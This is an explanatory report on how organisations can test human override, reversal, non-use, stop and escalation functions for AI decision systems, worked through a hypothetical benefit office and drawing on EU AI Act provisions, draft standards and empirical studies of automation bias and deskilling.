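# Testing human override and escalation functions in AI systems

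## What is being tested: the functions, the people and the rules

When an AI system helps to decide about people, money or machines, an organisation usually assigns somebody to watch over it. That person needs ways to set aside, change or undo an output, stop the system or work without it, and pass a case to someone better placed to judge it. Some of these functions are buttons and fields that a software company supplies, while others are office procedures, such as a paper form or a phone number. Testing aims to find out whether the functions work and whether people use them, before a bad output does damage.

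In a September 2026 report, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the idea that the mere presence of a person makes human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, discusses the report in *Human rights in the loop*. Crick adds, from an engineering perspective, that the reviewer must also have permission to act on an independent judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. Crick also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assume abilities that, on the evidence, people do not reliably have.

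### The benefit office and its functions

A hypothetical public office decides 1,000 applications for a benefit each week. An AI system reads every application and proposes a monthly amount. A trainee prepares the files and a caseworker decides the applications. A supervisor takes the hard cases, an administrator runs the software and the user accounts, and an auditor later checks the others' work. Under EU law, the company that developed and supplies the system is the *provider*, and the office that uses it is the *deployer*. The Act's definition of a deployer, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, expressly includes public authorities. An *overseer* is anyone the office assigns to supervise the system's outputs or operation and to intervene in them.

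Several people in the office can be overseers at once, some working more closely with individual cases than others. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone studies results over weeks and has the system retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the office, the caseworker does the real-time work. The administrator might notice that proposals for large families have been falling since spring, and the auditor might find that nobody acted on the decline.

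Suppose the system misses a mother's second child and proposes 412 euros a month instead of the correct 538. A caseworker *disregards* this output if she gives it no weight and works out the amount from the file. In another case, she might do this and arrive at the same figure as the system. She *overrides* the output if she replaces it with a human decision that takes effect, here by entering 538, which the office then pays.

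If nobody notices the mistake until the office has paid 412 euros for two months, it is too late for an override and the office needs a *reversal*, which means undoing an output that has already taken effect, together with its consequences where possible. As well as entering a new amount, the office has to pay the family 252 euros in arrears, and it may also have to correct a letter or a figure it has passed on to the housing department.

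The caseworker can also decide the application without looking at the proposal, and the office can handle every application that way for a week if it no longer trusts the system. Both are *non-use*. A *stop function* halts the system while it is operating, for example in the middle of an overnight batch of 300 proposals. The state in which the system stops matters a lot. In a *safe state*, it causes no further harm and people can take over its work. In the overnight batch, this means that no half-finished payment order goes to the bank and the staff can see in the morning which of the 300 applications still need a decision. *Escalation* passes a case or an alarm to a person with more authority or expertise, for example when the trainee spots the missing child and sends the file to the supervisor.

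Who can do which of these things depends partly on software. An *access profile* is the set of permissions that the software gives everyone in a certain role. A *permission* is what the software lets a person do, while *authority* is what the organisation entitles that person to do without penalty. A person can have either one without the other. The trainee's profile may let her make an override that the office's rules forbid. The caseworker may have every permission she needs but know that her manager counts each override against her.

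### Four questions a test can answer

A tester can ask whether each function works, whether the right person can reach it, whether that person uses it when needed, and whether using it improves the outcome. A *functional test* checks whether the function meets its specification when used and, if run from the overseer's own account, whether the overseer can reach it. An *effectiveness test* covers the last two questions. A good result on one question is weak evidence about the others, as the override in the benefit office shows.

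A tester opens the mother's case, replaces 412 with 538, saves, and finds 538 in the payment file, so the function works. But the tester had logged in as the administrator. When the caseworker opens the same case, the amount field may be greyed out, or it may accept her figure but hold it for approval by a supervisor who does not work on Fridays, when the payment run starts. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it. This caseworker is in that position, because her name is on the decision but she cannot correct the payment herself. Crick would count a manager's disapproval as the same kind of obstacle as the greyed-out field, since control depends on the organisation's rules as well as the technology.

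Suppose the office repairs all that, so that every caseworker can override any proposal at any hour. If 50 of the week's 1,000 proposals are wrong and the caseworkers override only four of them, the other 46 families get the wrong amount. The caseworkers may be short of time, or they may show *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The week looks fine in the log, which contains four overrides, all successful. The office learns that caseworkers are missing errors only if somebody decides a sample of cases afresh, or if testers plant wrong proposals and count how many the caseworkers catch.

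Training might help caseworkers catch more of the system's errors and still leave the office worse off. Suppose they now correct 30 of the 50 wrong proposals but, having grown suspicious, also change 60 of the 950 right ones to wrong amounts. The office then makes 80 wrong decisions a week, 20 that the staff missed and 60 that they introduced, whereas the system alone would have made 50.

Whether the overrides helped also depends on the size of the errors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. If each of the 30 corrected errors was worth 126 euros a month and each of the 60 new ones is worth five, the overrides removed 3,780 euros of monthly error and introduced 300. Most people, and certainly the families with the large errors, would call that an improvement. The office has to decide which harm it is measuring before it runs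 the test, so that it can't pick the more flattering figure afterwards.

It also has to decide what it expects of its overseers. The most modest aim that Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, where people take over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because people must recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding aim is synergy, where people override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone well enough that they and the system do better together than either would alone. Judged by the number of errors, the suspicious caseworkers achieve some error detection but fall far short of synergy.

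### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act lists most of these functions for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following, among other things. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14(4)(d)). They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state (Article 14(4)(e)). The list does not include escalation, which an office with trainees would probably need.

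Under Article 14(3), a system may need either or both of two kinds of oversight measure. The provider builds one kind into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the other for the deployer to carry out. In the example, the amount field came from the provider, but the rule about a supervisor's approval may well have come from the office. A provider who tested the field thoroughly at its own premises would not have found the Friday problem.

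Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, separately requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to do this. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show that the caseworker reports to the supervisor, but not that her account lets her enter an override or that the supervisor will back her when she does.

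Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed that date through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields, including employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety legislation covers. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14(4) or Article 26(2).

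A system that proposes benefit payments falls under essential services, so the office has until December 2027 to comply. The office should still record its reasons for this classification because, as IAPP notes, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, its function and how the organisation actually uses it.

### The standards in preparation

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop function must act or how many wrong outputs an overseer may miss. Technical standards are supposed to fill such gaps, and the postponement gives the European standards committee time to finish them, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the system meets the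 obligations the standard covers.

The candidate standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, issued it on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry, during which anyone could comment, ended on 7 October. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the example, that means the provider more than the office.

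DIN sells the draft, but the contents list is free. The list has separate clauses for "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition", which closely follow the wording of Article 14(4). Non-use and escalation have no headings of their own. There is also a clause on reaction timeframes, a group of clauses on measures that deployers implement, and a clause of less than a page on testing for automation bias. The headings don't show how demanding each clause is. Still, a provider who plans to rely on the standard has good reason to keep separate test results for each of the four functions, since a single entry reading "override tested" would leave three clauses without evidence.

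An international document, ISO/IEC 42105, gives guidance on similar topics to organisations of every type, whereas the European draft also contains requirements. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), lists 24 November 2025 as the start of the ballot on the draft, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) lists 16 February 2026 as the end of the German enquiry. An office that wants to cite the document should check whether a final edition has replaced the draft.

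### Checklists or empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, expect methods for checking whether an office meets these demands to range from simple checklists to empirical studies of overseers at work. Their sample checklist items come directly from Article 14 and ask whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust outputs, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could get through such a list quickly, but the benefit office could tick every item in a week when it pays 46 families the wrong amount. The list also has no natural end, because an auditor can always add another item on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

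In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by showing half the caseworkers an explanation beside each proposal and the other half none. These studies provide direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. The results also may not carry over to another setting, for example from caseworkers reviewing benefit amounts to radiologists reading scans.

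Some requirements are hard to test with either method because nobody agrees on the right answer. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, and no one has set a threshold for being sufficiently "aware" of automation bias. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation writes afterwards. The benefit office has less of this problem than most, because its own rules fix the correct amount for the great majority of applications, so a tester can usually tell whether an override was right.

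Langer and colleagues propose combining the two methods, so that an empirical test could supplement a checklist that does not give a sufficiently clear result. Their position paper argues for this but reports no trial of either method. The argument is convincing on cost, but the condition for adding the test looks too narrow. In the benefit office, the checklist gives a clear result because the field exists and the training took place, yet the wrong payments still go out.

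It would be safer to choose the method according to the question. A checklist can establish that a function exists and that somebody has formal authority to use it. To find out whether it works and whether the caseworker can reach it, someone has to log in as the caseworker and try it. This is already an empirical test, but it may take no more than an hour. The office can then reserve expensive studies for questions about use and outcomes, which cheaper methods can't answer, and fit their size to the harm that a missed error would cause.

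## Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output

The three acts differ in how much has to change afterwards. After a disregard, the office can keep the proposal on file but may not base any later step on it. After an override, the caseworker's figure has to appear in everything that follows. After a reversal, the office must also correct what it has already done.

A tester therefore needs to know everywhere the amount goes. In the benefit office, the case record holds both the system's proposal and the human decision. From there the amount goes into a payment file for the bank, a letter to the applicant and a report to the housing department, which uses it to set a rent subsidy. Every night a job recalculates all the cases and updates the proposals. The tests below run on copies of this software and the connected systems, with invented applicants, so that no real money moves.

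### A test for each function

| | Disregard | Override | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Two identical applications, with proposals of 300 and 900 euros | One application, with a proposal of 300 euros and no payment yet | The office has paid 300 euros for two months; the correct amount is 450 |
| Action | Caseworker decides both from the file and enters 450 | Caseworker replaces 300 with 450 | Caseworker corrects the amount from the first month |
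| Case record | The same decision in both cases | 300 as the proposal, 450 as the decision | 450 from the first month, with the old decision still visible |
| Payment file | 450 for both, on the same date | A single payment of 450 | 300 in arrears, once, then 450 a month |
| Letter | The same text in both cases | 450, with reasons that lead to 450 | A correction with both amounts and the arrears |
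| Housing department | 450 for both | 450 | 450, backdated |
| After the nightly recalculation | Both decisions unchanged | Decision unchanged | Decision unchanged, no second arrears payment |
| Pass criterion | The two cases differ only in the proposal | 450 everywhere until a person decides otherwise | The same position as if the office had decided 450 at the start, apart from exceptions that it has listed |

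For the disregard test, the tester enters the two proposals by hand. Since the files are identical and the caseworker reaches the same decision, any later difference between the cases must come from the proposals. Suppose the second case goes into a queue for extra checks because 450 is so far below 900. The office may want such a queue, but it means the system's output still affects how the office treats an applicant after the caseworker has disregarded that output.

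This test covers the software but does not show whether the caseworker gave the proposal any weight. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Other studies have found smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

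People may also be unable to report how an output influenced them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes evidence that decision-makers pay more attention to the factors an algorithm highlights, without realising it. A caseworker who honestly says that she ignored the algorithm's output could therefore be wrong.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes one partial remedy. Where time allows, an organisation can ask for the operator's own decision before showing her the system's. The caseworker would enter 450 before seeing the system's proposal of 300. A tester can check that the screen hides the proposal until she has saved her figure, and that the trainee's notes don't reveal it.

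### One override, from 300 to 450 euros

Suppose a man's rent has gone up, but the system proposes 300 euros because it read his old lease. The caseworker finds the new lease in the file, enters 450 and saves. A hurried tester would stop after seeing 450 on the caseworker's screen.

If a user changes a proposed payment from 300 to 450, the tester should open the payment file to check the amount. The program that writes the file may still read the proposal field, in which case the bank will pay 300. It may also treat the change as a top-up and send 150, or send both 300 and 450. The screen would look the same in all these cases.

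The letter can be wrong even when its amount is right. If the letter program takes the rent from the data the system extracted, the man reads that he will get 450 euros based on a rent that would entitle him to 300. He can't check the amount, and he may reasonably suspect that the office made a mistake in his favour. Under the EDPS guide, explanations should be good enough for the person concerned to understand, review and challenge the decision.

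On Monday night the recalculation job reads the old lease and calculates 300 again. It should store this as a new proposal and leave the decision unchanged, but a badly built job writes 300 into the decision field. If the payment file has already gone out, the man receives 450 euros in the first month and 300 in the second, although no one in the office has decided to cut his benefit.

The override function has failed, because the caseworker decided on a continuing monthly amount and her decision took effect for only one month. To find this fault, the tester has to move the copy's clock forward through at least two nightly runs and two payment files.

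Freezing every overridden amount would prevent the fault but cause others. If the office raises all benefits by 2% in July, the man should get 459 euros. An update that skips overridden cases leaves him on 450, and one that starts from the proposal puts him on 306. If he reports a new job in August, the system should make a new proposal for the caseworker to consider, while the existing decision stays in force. The tester therefore needs one case in which nothing changes, one with a general increase and one with new facts.

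Much of this trouble arises because the caseworker corrected the result but left the mistaken rent in place. If the software lets her enter the new rent, the recalculation will produce 450 and the letter will give the right reasons. This is usually the better repair, but the override still has to work because in other cases the data will be right and the calculation wrong.

### Extra screens, spent money and one-way overrides

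Some functions meet the definition but would be of little use on a busy day. Suppose a caseworker can accept a proposal with one click, but changing it takes ten more screens at 20 seconds each. The caseworker's figure takes effect, so this is an override. But if the office allows six minutes for each application, the extra screens take more than half of that time.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's capability to act from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on its effort and cost, among other things. A tester can likewise report both that the override works and that it takes 200 seconds longer than acceptance. Before the test, the office should set a limit on this extra time. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations working partly by changing the drawbacks of certain decisions, and having to go through ten screens is a drawback only for the caseworker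 who disagrees.

The hard part of reversing an output is usually undoing its effects outside the software. If an office has paid a man 300 euros a month instead of 450 for two months, it can pay him the 300 euros he is owed, but this won't undo a late fee from his landlord. If it paid 450 when 300 was correct, he has probably spent the extra money. The office can correct the record and future payments, but national law determines whether it may reclaim the overpayment, and reclaiming it may do more harm than the original error.

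The tester can require that the office has either undone each consequence or listed it with the name of the person who will deal with it, since it would be unreasonable to fail the function because money is gone. A downward reversal should also wait for a human decision before any demand for repayment. The EDPS guide describes what can happen otherwise, using Australia's Robodebt system as an example. Between 2016 and 2019 the system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data, and discrepancies often led to debt notices without adequate human oversight. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

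Now suppose that caseworkers may override a proposed amount to raise it but not to lower it. If 30 of the week's 50 wrong proposals are too low and 20 are too high, they can correct 30 at most. The test needs one proposal that is too low and one that is too high, and the result should read "override, upwards only". Article 14(4)(d) of the EU AI Act doesn't distinguish between directions, although the words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow such a limit. A caseworker who sees an amount that is too high still needs a way to get it corrected, such as referring it to a supervisor who may lower it.

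A one-way rule can be justified when one kind of error is far worse than the other. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk. A score that is too high takes up police time, but a killing that follows a score that is too low cannot be undone.

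A one-way rule also changes the effect of overseers' mistakes. Suppose caseworkers rework 100 correct proposals and end up 20 euros too high in half of them and 20 euros too low in the other half. If they can change amounts in both directions, 100 families get the wrong amount but the office's total bill stays the same. If they can only raise amounts, 50 families get the wrong amount and the office pays an extra 1,000 euros a month. An auditor who looks only at the number of errors would therefore prefer the one-way rule, even though it costs the office more.

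### Whether overrides correct errors

An office with functions that pass all these tests may conclude that people can override the system, so its errors get corrected. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The overseer can override an output with an effort that her working day allows.
2. She can tell wrong outputs from right ones.
3. She overrides an output when she believes that it is wrong.
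4. On balance, her decisions are better than the outputs they replace.
5. Her decisions stay in force.

Functional tests can establish that the override is usable and that it lasts. The other premises are about people, and the evidence on them is mixed.

The best-known evidence that overseers can recognise wrong outputs comes from an accidental fault in a tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered and disclosed that the fault had fed the tool wrong inputs,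 often zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a real choice. Workers sent 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory to be investigated, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken cases, so the gap between rightly and wrongly marked cases must be wider than nine points.

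The workers did better still with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the workers had evidently noticed a real difference.

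These findings support the premise that overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and they show that workers acted on disagreements when this meant asking a supervisor. However, "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have produced, which was itself only a prediction, and many of the differences were small. Most of the wrongly marked cases still went to investigation. The workers also had advantages that other overseers may lack. They had heard the call, could open the original records, which still held the correct information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might not do as well.

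Elsewhere, overseers have seldom overridden outputs. A 2014 study cited by AlgorithmWatch found that Spanish officers kept VioGén's automatic risk score in 95% of cases. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) reports the same figure from an audit by the Eticas Foundation, along with an analysis of 247 women murdered after a police evaluation. The system had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. The 95% figure alone doesn't show that officers missed errors, since most of the scores may have been right. It also doesn't show how often officers saw a problem but kept the score.

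The EDPS guide describes a case from Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 employment service advisers could formally change the category an algorithm had assigned to a job seeker. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In those offices, an error could stand even when an adviser recognised it and had the means to correct it.

Bail judges in one American city were willing to override an algorithm's recommendations, but their overrides mostly made outcomes worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and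 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

Simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so take on riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the yardstick is the misconduct that would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Their measure is the difference

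ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where M is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. A positive ΔM means that the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

Court records contain M(judge) but not M(algorithm), because some people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers used this to estimate the missing figure. They plotted each judge's release rate against misconduct among the people that judge released, then extended the resulting line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for groups of defendants below different risk scores.

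On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the mean rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a rule that released defendants at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, so their override rates would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

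This is strong evidence against assuming that an override improves a decision, and it agrees with Green's conclusion that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. But the setting gave the judges little chance to add anything. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. Call workers in Allegheny County could draw on a conversation and a full set of records. The contrast suggests that overseers help when they have relevant information that the system lacks or has misread, although neither study tested this directly.

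Field experiments from 2025 and 2026 add some conditional support for overrides. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a large European savings bank gave a human adviser the final say over investment advice from an AI system, and the quality of the advice did not suffer. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company to different override rules for the AI system that restocks the machines. Compared with workers who could not override the system, those with unlimited overrides reduced stock by 1.95% but also lost 1.19% of sales. A third group, limited to two downward changes per machine, reduced stock by 1.28% without losing sales, because they chose more carefully which products to change.

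So a limit on overrides can improve them. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an ASU News interview about a study of loan decisions, similarly reports that results improve when institutions structure when and how overrides occur. But the vending company's limit of two changes a day would be hard to defend in the benefit office, where a missed correction leaves a family with the wrong income.

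The most encouraging results on people and algorithms working together come from child protection, but these studies tested the effect of giving staff a risk score, not the effect of letting them override it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some families and not for others, and remained free to make their own decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo gave supervisors in Northampton County a score in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals and found fewer later reports of maltreatment.

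Both trials show that adding an algorithm to human judgement can help. To learn whether human overrides improve on the algorithm, researchers would also need a group in which the algorithm decided alone. This was legally and practically impossible in Grimon and Mills's trial, so Grimon and Mills estimated the comparison from their data. They concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone. This estimate is useful evidence for the premise about better decisions, but it is weaker than the finding on injuries.

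Bail judges had to predict what people would do, whereas the benefit office's rules usually determine the right amount. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found that people trust automation too much in tasks with a knowable answer and too little in tasks of prediction. If that pattern holds, the office should worry less about needless overrides than about wrong proposals that nobody changes.

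Checking debt claims for courts is closer to the caseworker's job, since reviewers compare documents with fixed requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers who saw a wrong AI recommendation tended to get the answer right slightly less often than reviewers who worked on the same cases without AI. Some followed the wrong recommendation even though they had the documents in front of them. The office should therefore check both that the software lets caseworkers change the 300 euros and that they open the lease before accepting that figure.

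## Deciding without the system: non-use and manual fallback

An AI system's proposal may still influence a caseworker who disregards it, because she has already seen it. Non-use avoids this. The EDPS guide cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

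Non-use in a single case hardly affects the office's work. A caseworker might leave one proposal unopened because the applicant's payslips are handwritten and she doubts that the system can read them, while the other 999 applications go ahead as usual. A suspension takes the system out of every decision until somebody ends it, so the office needs a person with the authority to order it, more staff time and a rule for the queue. (Halting software in the middle of a batch is a separate task, for the stop function.)

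An office can easily miss the moment to suspend an AI system. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes "silent degradation", in which a system keeps returning answers on time and in the right format while they become less accurate. Monitoring only for outages will not detect this. Shelby recommends defining in advance how bad the answers must get before the service counts as failed. The benefit office could suspend the system when a weekly sample of 100 proposals contains more than ten errors, and test the rule by giving the supervisor a sample with 15 errors.

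### A route and the information to decide

Non-use is possible only if a caseworker can reach a decision without the AI system. Some software can prevent this by opening the amount field only after a proposal has arrived, or by using the proposed amount to assign applications to caseworkers. To check for this, the tester disconnects the AI system from the copy of the office's software and has a caseworker process a new application through to the payment file and the letter. The test fails if any step waits for a proposal. To test non-use in a single case, the tester leaves the system on and checks that the caseworker can finish without opening the proposal.

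She also needs the information to decide unaided. The system both reads the documents and proposes an amount, and caseworkers may have come to rely on its list of incomes, rents and children. If the office hides the proposal but keeps the list, a lease that the system misread can still lead to the wrong amount.

A tester can give a caseworker 20 closed applications, remove everything the system produced, and write down each item she asks for. She may want the original lease or the table of rent limits. If the current rent limits exist only in the provider's software, the office can't decide these cases without the system, no matter how many people work there.

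### Staff time and the backlog

A case takes 6 minutes with the system and 20 minutes without it, so deciding 1,000 cases a week by hand takes about 333 staff hours instead of 100. If the office has only its usual 100 hours, it can decide 300 cases a week while the other 700 families wait. To keep up, it would need another 233 hours a week, or nearly seven full-time people on a 35-hour week who already know the benefit rules.

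The backlog also outlasts the suspension. When the system comes back after a week, the 700 waiting cases take 70 hours on top of normal work. With a combined ten hours of overtime a week, staff would need seven weeks to catch up.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), briefly covers fallbacks in *Human review*, a section of its AI audit toolkit. It suggests having a fallback option in case reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence, and agreeing a "stand in" time for the alternative so that developers can repair the system. It also suggests being able to move to a hybrid or manual model if the service fails. The ICO lists these as options to consider, separately from the measures it gives as ways to meet its expectations.

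Once the office has agreed how long manual work must be able to stand in for the system, it can work out what to prepare for. Two weeks would mean either 1,400 undecided cases or about 467 extra staff hours. If the office can't find the hours, it could decide the 300 most urgent cases each week and, if the law allows, make provisional payments to the other families. The ICO's example of a hybrid model, automated processing followed by a manual check, would be a poor choice when the system's proposals are unreliable, because caseworkers would still see them.

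Rules on continuity may not require any of this preparation. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case higher-impact systems become unavailable. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that existing rules on emergency operations and recovery do not require the ability to deliver a service without AI. An office could therefore have a good plan for restoring its system but no way to decide cases until then.

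### A planned day without the system

The office can test its whole fallback by working for a day without the system. Suppose four caseworkers each spend five hours a day on applications. In those 20 hours they decide 200 cases with the system, and the staffing plan predicts 60 without it.

The office should hold the drill on an ordinary day, with the usual absences and phone calls. As *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) points out, fallback procedures have to work when time is limited and the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere. A drill on a quiet day with the best caseworkers would give too favourable a result.

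Suppose the caseworkers finish 48 cases in the day, at 25 minutes each. At that rate, a week without the system would need 417 staff hours, compared with the planned 333. The day also adds 152 cases to the backlog, which will take about 15 hours to clear with the system back on.

To measure errors, a supervisor decides the same 48 cases without seeing the caseworkers' amounts, and finds that five were wrong. That is about 10%, but with so few cases the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 22%. A one-day drill is enough to expose a missing rent table or an unrealistic staffing plan, but to detect a gradual loss of skill, the office has to combine the results of several drills.

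In May 2026, the EDPS proposed that the EU's own institutions "periodically test operator decision-making without ADM support". The proposal is an item in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which also covers matters such as training and planted errors. The checklist gives no interval, sample size or pass mark for this test. The EDPS offers the checklist for self-assessment and says it is not a formal test of compliance.

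Good results with an AI system do not reliably predict how well people will do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute when they later worked alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more often.

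*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports firmer evidence from randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After 10 to 15 minutes with AI, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Neither study shows how a year of using the system affects an experienced caseworker.

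### Whether experts lose their skill

The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

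The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, but in only 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. With the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. The tool therefore seemed to help within the later period, but detection with it was no better than unaided detection had been before it was introduced.

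Because this was an observational before-and-after study, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested the heavier workload might explain the result. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have affected how much they found.

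The journal later published letters about the study. In one, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a possible process they call "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling practice with the AI off. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

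Two other studies found no overall decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years, with over 4,700 matched examinations, and saw no deterioration in their unaided work. The research team included developers of the AI system.

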